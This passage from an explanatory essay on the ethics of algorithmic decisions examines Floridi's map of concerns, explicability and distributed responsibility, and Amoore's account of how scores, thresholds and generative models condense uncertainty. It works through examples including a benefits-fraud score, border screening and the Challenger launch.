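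In the map, an algorithm turns data into evidence for some outcome, and that evidence then triggers an action. The evidence may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided, and the action may have unfair outcomes or transformative effects. A sixth concern, traceability, covers both the evidence and the action. Because the system does some of this work without human direction, it is also hard to say who is responsible for the result.

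### One refused claim

Suppose a housing benefit office uses a model trained on past investigations to give each claim a fraud score. It refuses a man's claim because the score is above the threshold it applies to all claims.

Evidence is inconclusive when it supports only a probability. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 160 fraudulent and 490 honest ones. If an office refuses every flagged claim, about three-quarters of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. The score also rests on correlations. If past fraudsters had often just opened a bank account, a claimant's new account counts against him whatever his reason for opening it. An office that refuses him on the score alone acts without enough justification, even if every calculation is correct.

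Evidence is inscrutable when the people who rely on it, or are harmed by it, cannot see how the data led to the conclusion. For example, a caseworker sees only a flag and the claimant receives only a letter. This concern corresponds to opacity.

Misguided evidence comes from bad data or bad assumptions. The office has records of fraud only where its inspectors looked for it. If they mostly visited two districts, the training data will show most of the fraud there, and an address in either district will raise a claimant's score.

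An outcome can be unfair even when the evidence is sound. If people with several short-term jobs do misreport their income more often, the model may flag the honest people among them more often than honest people with steady jobs, because of what others in similar work have done.

Transformative effects are changes in how people live and see the world, especially in their autonomy and privacy. After enough refusals, people entitled to benefits may stop applying for them or turn down casual work. The man also cannot protect himself by withholding his data, because the office builds its profile of a likely fraudster mostly from other people's data.

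Traceability is the difficulty of finding what caused a harm and who should answer for it. One agency supplied the bank data, a contractor trained the model, a manager set the threshold and a caseworker signed the letter, so each can blame another.

The map is useful because it separates faults that have different remedies. A perfect explanation of the man's score would deal with inscrutability and might reveal the problem with the two districts, but most of the people refused would still be honest. The categories overlap, since the inspectors' habits make the evidence misguided and the outcome unfair. The map also provides no way to choose between remedies that conflict. For example, removing addresses from the data might make the system fairer but its predictions worse.

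When Tsamados and colleagues, including Floridi, updated the review in 2021, their search found 4,891 papers. They read 180 in full and kept 118. They left all six categories in place and made most of their changes within them. They reject the idea that more data will resolve inconclusive evidence, since a larger dataset can also contain more chance correlations and reflect more past inequalities. They also report that the commonly used statistical definitions of fairness are generally incompatible with one another.

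Tsamados and colleagues adopt Floridi's earlier view that transparency is a "pro-ethical" condition: it has no ethical value in itself but can help or hinder things that do. If the benefits office published its list of features, only claimants with the right skills could use it to game the score. Too much technical detail can also leave people understanding less than before.

The update also develops the concern about traceability by adding the idea of agency laundering, in which an organisation distances itself from a wrong by blaming its algorithm. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham use Facebook as an example. ProPublica reporters found that Facebook's system let advertisers target an openly antisemitic category with more than 2,200 members. Facebook replied that algorithms had created the category from what users typed into their profiles. The only gap that Tsamados and colleagues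 acknowledge in the original map is that it did not explicitly cover the deliberate use of algorithms for social good.

### Explicability as a fifth principle

Floridi's main proposal for dealing with the problems in the map came two years later. In *AI4People* (2018), a set of recommendations for a "good AI society", he and his colleagues adopted the four principles that many medical ethicists use: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Floridi and Cowls compared six sets of AI principles from different organisations, containing 47 principles in total, and argued that the same five could summarise them.

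Explicability combines intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" It is meant to make the other four principles usable. The benefits office needs some understanding of what its model does to tell whether the model does good or harm. To choose sensibly between the model and a caseworker, it also needs to know how the model would act in the caseworker's place, which is how Floridi and colleagues connect explicability to autonomy. Justice requires somebody to answer for a wrongful refusal, and that requires some idea of why it happened.

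Some critics in medical ethics object that if explicability only serves the other four principles, it is a means to them and not a fifth principle. They seem right, and Floridi's view of transparency as pro-ethical also suggests that explicability is a means. Either way, if the office cannot treat claimants justly without knowing how its model works, it has to find out.

### Does the demand fall on the system or on the decision?

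The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) raises a more serious objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. He expects an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. The child is the same, so the need for an explanation must come from what she did. Likewise, Robbins argues that refusing a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a machine does it, but choosing a move in the board game Go does not.

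A general requirement that AI be explicable would therefore rule out harmless and useful systems. One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was accurate 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks we should judge such a system by its accuracy, not its reasons.

Floridi and colleagues had limited their proposal to systems that make "socially significant decisions", so it did not cover systems that play Go. Robbins replies that anyone who specifies such a limit precisely has made a list of decisions that need explaining, and that the principle then no longer has anything to do with AI.

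Robbins also thinks the principle defeats itself. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. If a model refused a loan because the applicant was short, the loan officer would have to know that height is irrelevant. But someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that people should not use machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation.

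This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people can know which facts may count without knowing how much each should count. A benefits officer may be certain that undeclared income matters and height does not, but not know how to weigh a late report against a second employer. Training can supply the weights within limits that people set, and the resulting model can still be readable, as with Singh and Castillo's scoring systems. So there is a third option besides opaque models and handwritten rules, at least where the data consist of meaningful recorded facts.

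On the first argument, Robbins seems right that it is the decision that needs explaining, but this doesn't exempt the system from requirements. A manager can ask a caseworker for her reasons after the event. A model's grounds can be recovered only if someone chose or designed the model to allow this before the first claim arrived. In practice, a requirement on a type of decision therefore becomes a requirement on any system that makes decisions of that type.

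Robbins's argument also concerns only intelligibility. Somebody should be responsible for how the emergency-call software works, even if nobody needs its outputs explained. Robbins says the software cannot cause harm, since a missed cardiac arrest would have been missed without it. But he concedes in a note that operators might come to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that there is no cardiac arrest.

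Stefan Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts that the final decision is what people must be able to explain, and concludes that institutions should avoid systems whose output has nearly the same content as the decision, because the human then only checks that output. The fraud score is one such system. A tool that points out two mismatched income entries would be different, since the caseworker could check the entries herself and give the mismatch as her reason, without knowing how the tool found it.

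Buijsman also argues that general information about a system, such as its purpose and error rates, is not enough. It helps people challenge the use of the system, but a claimant who accepts every fact in his file may still want to dispute the reasoning that led from those facts to a refusal, and he can't do that without knowing what the reasoning was.

### The explanation game

Even if the man is owed an explanation, many different ones might be true. David Watson and Floridi proposed a way to choose between them in *The Explanation Game* (2020). They imagine players who cooperate to explain a single prediction by exchanging questions and answers. The players judge each explanation on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Accuracy is how well it matches the model's behaviour, including what the model would do with different inputs. Simplicity is how little the person asking has to take in.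 Relevance is how useful it is for that person's purposes.

These criteria pull against one another. Here are four made-up explanations of the refusal, scored for a claimant who wants to appeal:

| Explanation | Similar claims for which it predicts the result | Facts used | Usefulness to the claimant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He reported income late | 80% | 1 | High |
| He reported income late, has two employers and moved recently | 92% | 3 | High |
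| His postcode, age and length of claim | 75% | 3 | Low |
| The full calculation | 100% | 60 | None |

The explanation based on postcode, age and length of claim can be ruled out, because the one that mentions two employers uses the same number of facts and is more accurate and more useful. None of the remaining three beats another on every criterion. They form what economists call a Pareto frontier, a set of options where improving on one criterion means doing worse on another. Watson and Floridi's players look for this frontier and do not expect to find a single best explanation.

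The result depends on the question being asked. An auditor asking whether the office penalises certain districts would find the postcode explanation the most relevant of the four, so for her it would be on the frontier. The result also depends on what Floridi calls the level of abstraction, the set of features someone uses to describe a thing. One can describe the refusal in terms of dates and payments, hidden units and weights, or the office's policy on fraud. In Watson and Floridi's game, the players complete separate rounds at different levels.

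Explanation in this game is relative to the question and level of abstraction the players choose, but it is not arbitrary, because some answers are worse than others once those are fixed. The game also helps with disagreements between explanation methods, because it requires the players to say which question they are asking.

Watson and Floridi describe conditions under which the game almost surely reaches the best explanations in a manageable amount of computing time. But the game is an idealisation, and in practice the players may not cooperate as it assumes. A benefits office defending a refusal could offer whichever explanation on the frontier suited it, perhaps the one that omits the recent move. The game also scores an explanation's accuracy against the model, so an explanation could score perfectly even though the man is honest and the model is wrong about him. Tsamados and colleagues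 class the game with approaches that fit an explanation to the person receiving it, rather than describing the model in the same way for everyone. Fitting the explanation to the person is probably right for claimants, but an auditor looking for a pattern across thousands of refusals also needs the general description.

### Responsibility without fault

The accountability half of explicability is hard to satisfy because the contractor who trained the fraud model and the manager who set its threshold may both have done their jobs acceptably. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) discusses "distributed moral actions", which are good or bad results of interactions that are morally neutral in themselves. The actors may be people, programs or mixed groups.

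Floridi thinks ethicists have neglected such cases because they concentrate on intentions. Alice and Bob might each intend a different action, and the two actions might together cause a harm that neither intended. If responsibility requires intention, nobody is responsible for that harm.

Floridi therefore starts from the person or system affected. If they are worse off, something needs correcting, whatever anyone intended. He borrows the idea of backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards from a neural network's error to adjust its weights, and applies it to society:

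1. Identify the harm.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible by default. An agent that can show it was not involved is released.
4. Correct the result by changing how the agents behave, for example through laws, codes of conduct or incentives.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

The third step resembles strict liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not negligent. Everyone must also know the rule in advance. If the contractor knows it will share responsibility for wrongful refusals, it has a reason to ask what threshold the manager intends to use.

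Two Dutch Supreme Court cases show how this might work. In 1948 the court held three cyclists entirely responsible for riding side by side when traffic rules allowed only two. This included the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because any of the three could easily have put things right. In a 1931 case, four boats were moored side by side where only three were allowed. The court held only the fourth responsible, since the other three would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

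The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. A person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it, be able to know and consider the possible consequences, and be able to choose freely. Floridi's default keeps only the causal connection, and he accepts that this can be unfair. In some tragic cases, he says, people find themselves responsible for things they could not have prevented. In other cases, the advance warning partly makes up for the missing intention, and the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish.

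That defence works better for some meanings of "responsible" than for others. It is reasonable to expect everyone who contributed to a wrongful refusal to help correct it and to change what they do next. Blaming them all is much harder to defend, and Floridi is inconsistent about this, because he also defines responsibility as being open to blame or praise. The court cases don't support equal responsibility either, since the cyclists and the boats differed in how easily they could fix the problem. Real backpropagation also adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. Both comparisons suggest that responsibility should vary with a person's power to change the result. Floridi allows this as a refinement, noting that a successful executive can challenge a bad policy more easily than a young employee can. On that version, the manager who set the threshold would answer for much more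 than the caseworker who signed the letter.

Floridi's proposal also has practical problems. He worries that people who face full responsibility for whatever a network does may refuse to take part in it, and he suggests incentives and something like insurance in response. His second step may also be impossible to carry out. Tsamados and colleagues cite research showing that once data enter the commercial data broker market, nobody can trace many of them to their original source.

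The attraction of the proposal for opaque systems is that it does not depend on an explanation of the output. The office can know that its refusals harm honest people, and who built and runs the system, without knowing why the model gave this man a high score. (There are other responses to the worry that nobody is responsible for what such systems do.)

### Certainty, scope and agency

More recently Floridi has lowered his expectations of explanation. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suggests that no AI system can be both provably correct and able to handle the full variety of the real world. A calculator for single-digit sums can be perfectly reliable because it accepts so little. A language model accepts almost any text, and some of its answers will be wrong. He puts this as a formula for any sufficiently expressive system M:

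C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

C(M) is certainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of error on the input where the system is most likely to go wrong. S(M) is scope, defined as the Kolmogorov complexity of the possible inputs plus that of the possible outputs. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates something. The constant k is the same for every system, and Floridi puts it between 0 and 1.

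The idea is plausible, but the formula does not capture it. A model like the loan network always gives the same output for the same input, so if each input has one correct answer, its probability of error on that input is either 0 or 1. Its certainty is then 1 if it is right on every possible input and 0 otherwise. A model that is wrong about one applicant in a million therefore gets the same value as one that is wrong about every applicant.

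The measure of scope has problems too. A very short program can generate every possible text, so an enormous range of inputs may have low complexity. And since program length comes in whole bits, a k below 1 would exclude even the formally verified software that Floridi gives as an example of certainty. The conjecture is better treated as a rule of thumb. Floridi presents it as open and suspects it will turn out to be an empirical regularity.

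Floridi infers that looking for a single definitive explanation of each output may be misguided, and that people should instead get truthful and informative accounts of how a system works in general and what risks remain. This does not follow from the trade-off, because a system can be fallible without being opaque. The two-feature loan formula will misjudge many borrowers, yet anyone can explain each of its scores exactly. General accounts would also give the benefit claimant less than the 2018 proposal, which offered a clear explanation of the process behind the decision in his own case.

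His advice on design is more helpful. He recommends a small core of verified rules, surrounded by learned components whose outputs other parts of the system check. The benefits office could keep its income limits and entitlement rules in ordinary code, and use the trained model only to suggest which entries a caseworker should look at. Buijsman recommends something similar, for different reasons.

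Floridi also argued in *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025) that AI is a new form of agency, not of intelligence. Such systems can succeed without intelligence at tasks that would require it from a human. This fits his account of responsibility, which requires only that agents can interact, regulate their own actions to some extent and learn. The claim is easy to accept for a fraud score but more contestable for language models, given evidence such as the rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned in advance. If Floridi is right, the benefits office cannot treat its model as having reasons it has yet to disclose. Explanation methods may recover some of the causes of the score, but the reasons for refusing the benefits claim have to come from the people who chose to act on that score.

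## What happens at the point of decision, on Amoore's account?

Floridi and his co-authors treat a score as evidence and ask how good it is, whereas Louise Amoore concentrates on the moment when somebody acts on it. She argues that a system can contain a great deal of uncertainty up to that moment and still produce a decision that everybody treats as settled. Much of her evidence comes from interviews with designers of border-control software, which she was already conducting in 2009.

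### From travel records to a risk flag

In *Data derivatives*, Amoore (2011) described the software behind e-Borders, a British programme for screening travellers. Its designers used association rules to link scattered records, including past bookings, card payments and in-flight meals. In one of her illustrations, a rule flags a passenger for detention if he has been to Pakistan, stayed for more than three months and flown on a ticket that someone else paid for. The designers needed only a correlation that an officer could act on, whether or not any of these facts caused terrorism.

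Amoore named the resulting flag after the financial derivative, which lets investors trade on the risk of thousands of mortgages without examining the houses. A border officer likewise gets a flag about what a passenger might do, without the records behind it. She included a version of this article in her book *The Politics of Possibility* (2013). In Machine learning political orders, Amoore (2022) summarised the book's main contrast. Statistical risk management tries to avert harms by calculating their probability, whereas security agencies had begun to act on possibilities, however improbable.

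People wrote the e-Borders rules, so anyone with access could read them. In *Doubtful Algorithms* (published in 2019 as *Doubt and the Algorithm*) and the book *Cloud Ethics* (2020), Amoore then turned to neural networks, whose designers do not write the rules.

A visa office might train a network on past applications that officials have labelled "left on time" or "overstayed". These labelled records are the ground truth. Amoore uses the term much as engineers do, but she stresses that the network's outputs are judged against the records, and against the world only through them. If officials looked harder for overstayers from certain countries, the network learns the resulting pattern as correct. Sometimes nobody labels the records, and software sorts them into clusters that serve as the standard of what is normal.

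A new applicant's record is close to those of a cluster of people who overstayed. Amoore uses "attribute" to mean both a property of that cluster in the data and a trait that officials ascribe to the applicant, because she thinks people move easily from one to the other.

Amoore uses the aperture, the opening that lets light into a camera, as a metaphor for how algorithms change what people can see. McElroy, reviewing *Cloud Ethics*, connects it to Amoore's distinction between two ways of studying cloud computing. "Cloud I" concerns what algorithms observe, represent and classify, and "Cloud II" concerns how they alter what people can perceive. An officer working from a ranked list, for example, may notice patterns that no single file would reveal but never read the applicant's covering letter.

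A regime of recognition is the arrangement of data, labels and thresholds that determines what counts as a normal application, a familiar face or a threat. In The Good Robot interview *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore*, Amoore recalls a computer scientist who worked both on medical diagnosis and on recognising people by their gait. The scientist told her that designers first need "to know what good looks like" and can then look for departures from it.

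### One output from many possibilities

Amoore's central claim is easier to assess as a series of steps:

1. A trained network contains many weighted possibilities. Slightly different weights, or different training data, would have given this applicant another score.
2. The network has to reduce all of this to one output, a number between 0 and 1. Amoore calls this condensation.
3. The visa office acts on the number, for instance by refusing everyone above a threshold.
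4. The alternatives then drop out of sight. The officer sees a refusal and not how nearly the result went the other way. This is what Amoore means when she writes that the decision is "beyond doubt". She does not mean that anyone has become certain.
5. The doubt is still there in the weights, the threshold and the labels, but it no longer makes any difference to the applicant.

In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore calls the result a "double political foreclosure". The condensation makes a hard political question look resolved, and the system also rules out claims in advance because it responds only to attributes it can already recognise. *For cloud ethics*, an essay on the book, restates this as a limit on what people can know, imposed by condensation, and a limit on what they can do, imposed by acting in advance on the output. Amoore told The Good Robot that a visa applicant loses both an alternative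 future and an alternative reading of her application.

The second step is too strong as she states it. Many networks produce more than one number. An image classifier gives a probability for each label, and a language model gives one for every possible next word. Even a single score can show doubt, since 0.60, if accurate, means that four in ten such applicants would leave on time. The visa office turns that score into a plain refusal by applying a threshold it chose, so her claim is more about institutions than about computation.

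A score doesn't show which model produced it, however. The two-feature loan formula and the small neural network both gave the same applicant 0.60 through quite different calculations. The score also reflects doubt about the applicant but not about the model, so it doesn't show that an equally accurate model would have given her 0.40.

### Adjusting the model until it fits

One designer told Amoore that he "plays with" his neural networks. He had trained an experimental model on past travel and immigration records and took it to the uniformed border team in the next building to test it against the outputs they had specified. Designers like him adjust the weights in one of the hidden layers, check whether the risk scores move towards the target, and adjust again. A small change to the weights can move a traveller's score from a pass to a stop, and the officer who stops her will not know that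 the weights were changed.

The threshold can move too. Amoore quotes a handbook by the computer scientists Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, who tell designers to experiment with a model's sensitivity to balance catching everything unusual against raising more alarms than staff can handle. If the officers on a shift can question 40 people, the designers have a reason to set the threshold so that about 40 people score above it. The next person on the list is then let through because of the staff rota, although she would have been stopped with the same record on a shift with more officers.

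Amoore describes the designer's work in a few sentences and gives no figures, so we learn that such tuning happens but not how much difference it makes. Training a model means fitting it to a target, so the fitting is not suspicious in itself, and the interesting question is who sets the target.

In *Machine learning political orders*, Amoore argues that governments increasingly start from a target, such as a cap on immigration or the number of intensive care beds, and adjust everything else until the model meets it. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze wrote that a problem always has the solution it deserves, meaning that how people state a problem limits the answers they can find. Amoore reverses this, arguing that the chosen solution now limits how people state the problem. For example, once a visa office has fixed the number of refusals, it stops asking what a border is for and asks only which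 model weights will produce that number.

However, governments set quotas long before they had neural networks, and a parliament can argue about a cap whether or not a model enforces it. Amoore's argument is stronger for the many small adjustments that follow, which look like engineering and don't occur to anyone as something to debate.

### Errors as training material

Amoore argues that false positives "can never be errors" in the system's own terms, because they too are used to revise the rules. At e-Borders, for example, the rules picked out one-way tickets that a third party had bought less than five days before travel. This produced clusters of false alarms on ski routes, where insurance companies were flying injured skiers home, and the designers used them to improve the rule by adding the flight route. She therefore thinks the usual criticism of these systems, that they make mistakes,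 is misdirected.

She makes a similar argument about bias. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged a Home Office algorithm that sorted visa applications into high, medium and low risk, partly by nationality, and the Home Office backed down. Amoore argues that with machine learning, removing nationality from the inputs is not enough, since a model can arrive at much the same grouping from travel history, family relationships and time spent abroad. She is right that this can happen, and an auditor can test whether a particular model does it by comparing its scores across nationalities.

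Amoore's conclusion about errors holds for developers but not for everyone else. A false alarm may improve next year's model, but the border force has still detained an innocent person, and enough such cases are a good reason to switch the system off. The many reoffenders whom RisCanvi missed also count against it, even if their cases improve a later version. Many models stay fixed between updates, and their developers learn nothing from a mistake that nobody records.

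Visa refusals are harder to check, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to leave on time. The records then contain no sign that the refusal was wrong. Amoore's claim that error cannot refute the system is most convincing here, but for a different reason from hers, since the designers never see the errors and so cannot absorb them.

### The *Challenger* launch

Amoore's longest example is a decision that people made without machine learning. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and on earlier flights hot gas had sometimes leaked past these seals and eroded them. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Thiokol, warned NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and the forecast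 was much colder. NASA's managers replied that the evidence was incomplete, since seals had also leaked in warmer weather, and they left temperature out of the decision. They also had a record of 24 shuttle flights without a loss.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. As Amoore tells it, NASA put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and Feynman pointed out that this would mean flying a shuttle every day for 300 years between accidents. He asked engineers who had worked on different components to write their own estimates on slips of paper. The seal engineers wrote 1 in 25, and the estimate for the engines was 1 in 200. At a public meeting he clamped a piece of O-ring and dropped it into iced water, and it "broke apart". He then refused to sign the commission's report because a late recommendation commended NASA, and his own findings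 appeared as an appendix. In Amoore's view, NASA had lost the engineers' doubts by aggregating them into one figure, and Feynman restored them.

The flight record could not support NASA's figure. If every flight carries the same independent risk p, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is (1 − p)²⁴.

| Risk of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
| --- | --- |
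| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 200 | 89% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 11.7% (about 1 in 9) | 5% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, the record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. It favoured a rate of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 25, but by less than three to one.

Amoore's account differs in several places from Feynman's appendix and his memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* Feynman squeezed the rubber in the clamp, cooled it and released it. It did not break, but for some seconds it did not spring back. Amoore does quote his remark that the cold rubber had "no resilience". The difference between breaking and failing to spring back matters because the seal had to expand almost instantly to close the gap when the joint flexed at ignition, and cold rubber was too slow.

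According to the appendix, the figure of 1 in 25 came from a range safety officer, not the seal engineers. The officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights of all kinds. The slips of paper came from three engine engineers, who estimated about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, and from their manager, who eventually said 1 in 100,000. Feynman threatened to withdraw his signature, but signed after the commission relabelled the disputed recommendation a "concluding thought" and agreed to print his appendix.

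These corrections weaken her reading. Amoore presents the high estimates as something the engineers felt through their contact with the materials, and she thinks Feynman wanted to dramatise the impossibility of calculating the risk. But the most pessimistic estimate was itself an aggregate, drawn from a far longer record than 24 flights, and Feynman thought NASA's number was wrong. The shuttle flew 135 missions and was lost on two, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimates were much closer than NASA's. A single output also did not hide the doubt from NASA's managers, who heard Thiokol's objection the night before the launch and argued against it.

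Another passage in Feynman's memoir would have suited Amoore's argument better. After reading NASA's calculation for the engine, Feynman concluded that someone had chosen the failure rates of the individual parts so they would add up to 1 in 100,000. Amoore criticises the same practice of working back from a target in machine learning.

### Can a system keep its doubt?

An obvious reply to Amoore is that designers can build a system that refers uncertain cases to a person. The visa office could automatically refuse applicants who score above 0.8, approve those who score below 0.3 and send the rest to an official. It could also train several equally accurate models and refer every applicant for whom their predictions differ. Applying this second method to Singh and Castillo's scoring systems would mean referring around 30% of prisoners.

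Such a system does not condense every case into a yes or no, so Amoore is wrong if she means that the software makes this unavoidable. But the remedy is only partial, because the office now has two thresholds instead of one, and an applicant who scores 0.81 still gets a refusal that gives no indication of doubt. A model can also give confident scores to people unlike anyone in its training data, and the system may then not refer some of those who most need a second look. And the official must eventually grant the visa or refuse it. That final condensation would happen without machines too, as Amoore would agree, since she holds that human deciders cannot fully account for themselves either.

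Amoore does not think that having an official review an output before anyone acts on it solves the problem. She calls this reviewer, the human in the loop, an "impossible figure". When facial recognition software picks someone out in the street, a police officer supposedly makes the real decision to stop them. But the officer cannot perceive the weights, the threshold or the bias in the training data, and so cannot assess the doubts behind the match. Amoore also describes a sales pitch by Recorded Future for software that scans the web for threats and attaches "a human readable motivation" to its judgement, so that someone can authorise action. This gives an official something to agree with, but it may be no more faithful than other post hoc explanations.

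Amoore is right that the officer cannot audit the match. He may not need to, if he has other evidence. He can ask for identification and look at the man's face. The admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied also had other evidence, and the scores barely swayed them. The reviewer becomes impossible when the score is all he has, or when he has no time to look at anything else. (Experiments on how well people oversee such systems give a more detailed picture.)

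### From scores to courses of action

Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A world model* that generative AI also condenses possibilities, even though a language model produces pages of text instead of one number. A classifier learns to match inputs to labels, whereas a generative model estimates the probability distribution from which its training data might have come, then samples from that estimate to produce something new.

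This changes the role of ground truth. The visa network at least learns to match a label, even if the label is biased. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of unlabelled text, and this training rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true.

Sensitive information is also harder to remove because the model compresses its training data into a much smaller internal representation, and in doing so picks up connections that nobody labelled. Amoore and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the words "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The model supplied "Polish", having inferred that the examples were about nationality. In 2023 the Home Office invited AI developers to a three-day event on the asylum backlog and offered the prospect of finding trends in thousands of hours of past interviews.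 Removing the nationality field from those claims would not stop a model that can make such inferences from sorting them by nationality.

The main example in *A world model* is a demonstration video by the American software company Palantir. In the video, software detects unusual military activity in eastern Europe, and an operator asks a language model to "generate three courses of action" for targeting the enemy equipment. The model offers an air strike, long-range artillery or a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues see this as condensing to three outputs instead of one. They ask what kind of distribution the model would have to learn before it proposed de-escalation, or a review of the evidence for an attack.

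A different question might have been enough to make the model suggest de-escalation. The operator asked for three options for targeting the equipment, which already excluded it. The example is therefore better evidence about prompts, the instructions that users type, than about what the model had learned. Because the model samples its answers, the commander can recover some of the discarded possibilities by running the same prompt again, but he will mostly get more ways to attack. He has less information than a visa officer with a score of 0.60, because three options in fluent English do not show how likely the model was to offer others.

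Amoore and colleagues briefly discuss the prompt. In earlier systems, designers trained a model and officials then used it. A prompt blurs this division because it both guides the model's behaviour and is the means of using it. When a model follows a written instruction without any examples of the task, engineers call this zero-shot learning. Amoore and colleagues write of a "zero shot politics" in which governments expect to handle any new problem this way. They mention a British trial in which a language model would draft replies to parliamentary questions. They worry that when a government uses such a model to consider closing a hospital, the model will have limited the options before any minister sees them.

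By 2026 the concern was no longer limited to trials. An official involved in bringing AI into British government told Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, that an act of parliament already contained text from a language model, and that officials had decided not to publicise it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he does not use them at all in his capacity as minister. If ministries treat such use as outside a minister's official role, outsiders will have no official record of what he asked and no way to tell which options his questions had already excluded.

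## What does Amoore put in place of transparency, and does it work?

Amoore thinks neither people nor machines can fully show how they reach a decision. She therefore sees a problem with the obvious remedy for scores that hide the doubts behind them, which is to make lenders and governments show how they produced those scores.

### The case for opening the black box

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made the best-known case for that remedy in *The Black Box Society* (2015). People can observe a black box's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other. Pasquale found that companies in credit scoring, internet search and finance learn more and more about people, while trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements stop people from learning what the companies do with the information. A small business that disappears from the first page of search results cannot tell whether it broke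 a rule or the search company was favouring its own product, and it can't complain effectively because the search company holds the evidence.

Pasquale's main proposal is "qualified transparency", in which regulators or independent auditors inspect a system in confidence. He does not ask companies to publish everything, because he knows that a firm can defeat disclosure by burying the important facts in documents or by making its products needlessly complicated. Confidential inspection also protects trade secrets and keeps the details from people who would use them to cheat. The auditors do not need to understand everything about the system. To check whether a search company demotes its rivals, for example, they need records of the relevant changes to the ranking, but not a complete theory of how the ranking works.

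Pasquale also has little faith in technical repairs. His Real Life essay *Odd Numbers* argues that industry's sense of what is realistic shapes research on algorithms, so that campaigns against surveillance turn into proposals for facial recognition that works equally well on every face. Amoore shares this worry, but she and Pasquale disagree about what an inspection could find.

### Amoore's argument

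Her argument has five steps:

1. People are partly opaque to themselves, so nobody can give a complete account of why they acted.
2. All knowledge is situated. Nobody can stand outside a system and see the whole of it.
3. An algorithm has no single author, and its source code (the instructions that programmers wrote) does not contain everything that shapes its output.
4. Opening the black box therefore cannot produce a complete account, and neither can handing the decision back to a human.
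5. So ethics has to begin from partial accounts, which are incomplete and come from a particular position.

The idea that people are opaque to themselves comes from the philosopher Judith Butler. In *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005), Butler argues that a person's story about herself always has gaps. Other people shaped her before she was old enough to remember. She has to tell the story in a language, and by standards of conduct, that she did not invent. She also tells it to somebody, whose expectations affect what she says. Butler does not offer this as an excuse for bad behaviour. Someone who knows that her own account has gaps should be slower to condemn other people for theirs. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, Amoore extends the point to machines. Algorithms did not bring opacity into a world of people who understood themselves, but made an old condition easier to notice. (How well people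 in fact know their own reasons is a question for psychologists.)

The term "situated knowledge" comes from the historian of science Donna Haraway. Her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges* attacks the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere in particular. She also rejects the idea that every view is as good as any other, which she regards as the same trick in another form. She thinks people see more reliably when they admit where they are standing, and that they then have to answer for what they claim to see. Amoore adds that everyone's data help to train these systems, so no critic can judge them from outside. But an auditor whose own travel records are in the training data can still count how many innocent people the border software stops.

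Amoore bases her claim about authors on two French philosophers. Michel Foucault argued that "author" is a role that societies attach to a name so that they can credit or punish someone for a text. Jacques Derrida argued that writing continues to have effects its writer did not foresee. Amoore sees software in the same way, because engineers keep revising a model's weights, which come from the records of thousands of people. She criticizes a bill before New York's city council in 2017 that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their decision systems. In a passage that Erin McElroy quotes in Society and Space, she objects that the writing of an algorithm goes far beyond its source code.

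Amoore is right about trained models, because the code that trains a network reveals very little about how the finished network will score anyone. But the New York bill would also have let the public submit data to a system and see the result. This tests how a system behaves, even if it has no author or readable rule.

One of Amoore's own cases also supports transparency. According to Guha, in *Louise Amoore, ‘Cloud Ethics’*, Amoore uses the American criminal case United States v. Kevin Johnson to show that examining source code did not reveal racial prejudice. The software in that case, an ordinary program that did not learn from data, estimated how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect. When the judge let the defence examine the code, the defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes discarded data without notifying users. The defence therefore had good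 reason to want access to the code, even though the code did not give a complete account of anything.

### What a partial account contains

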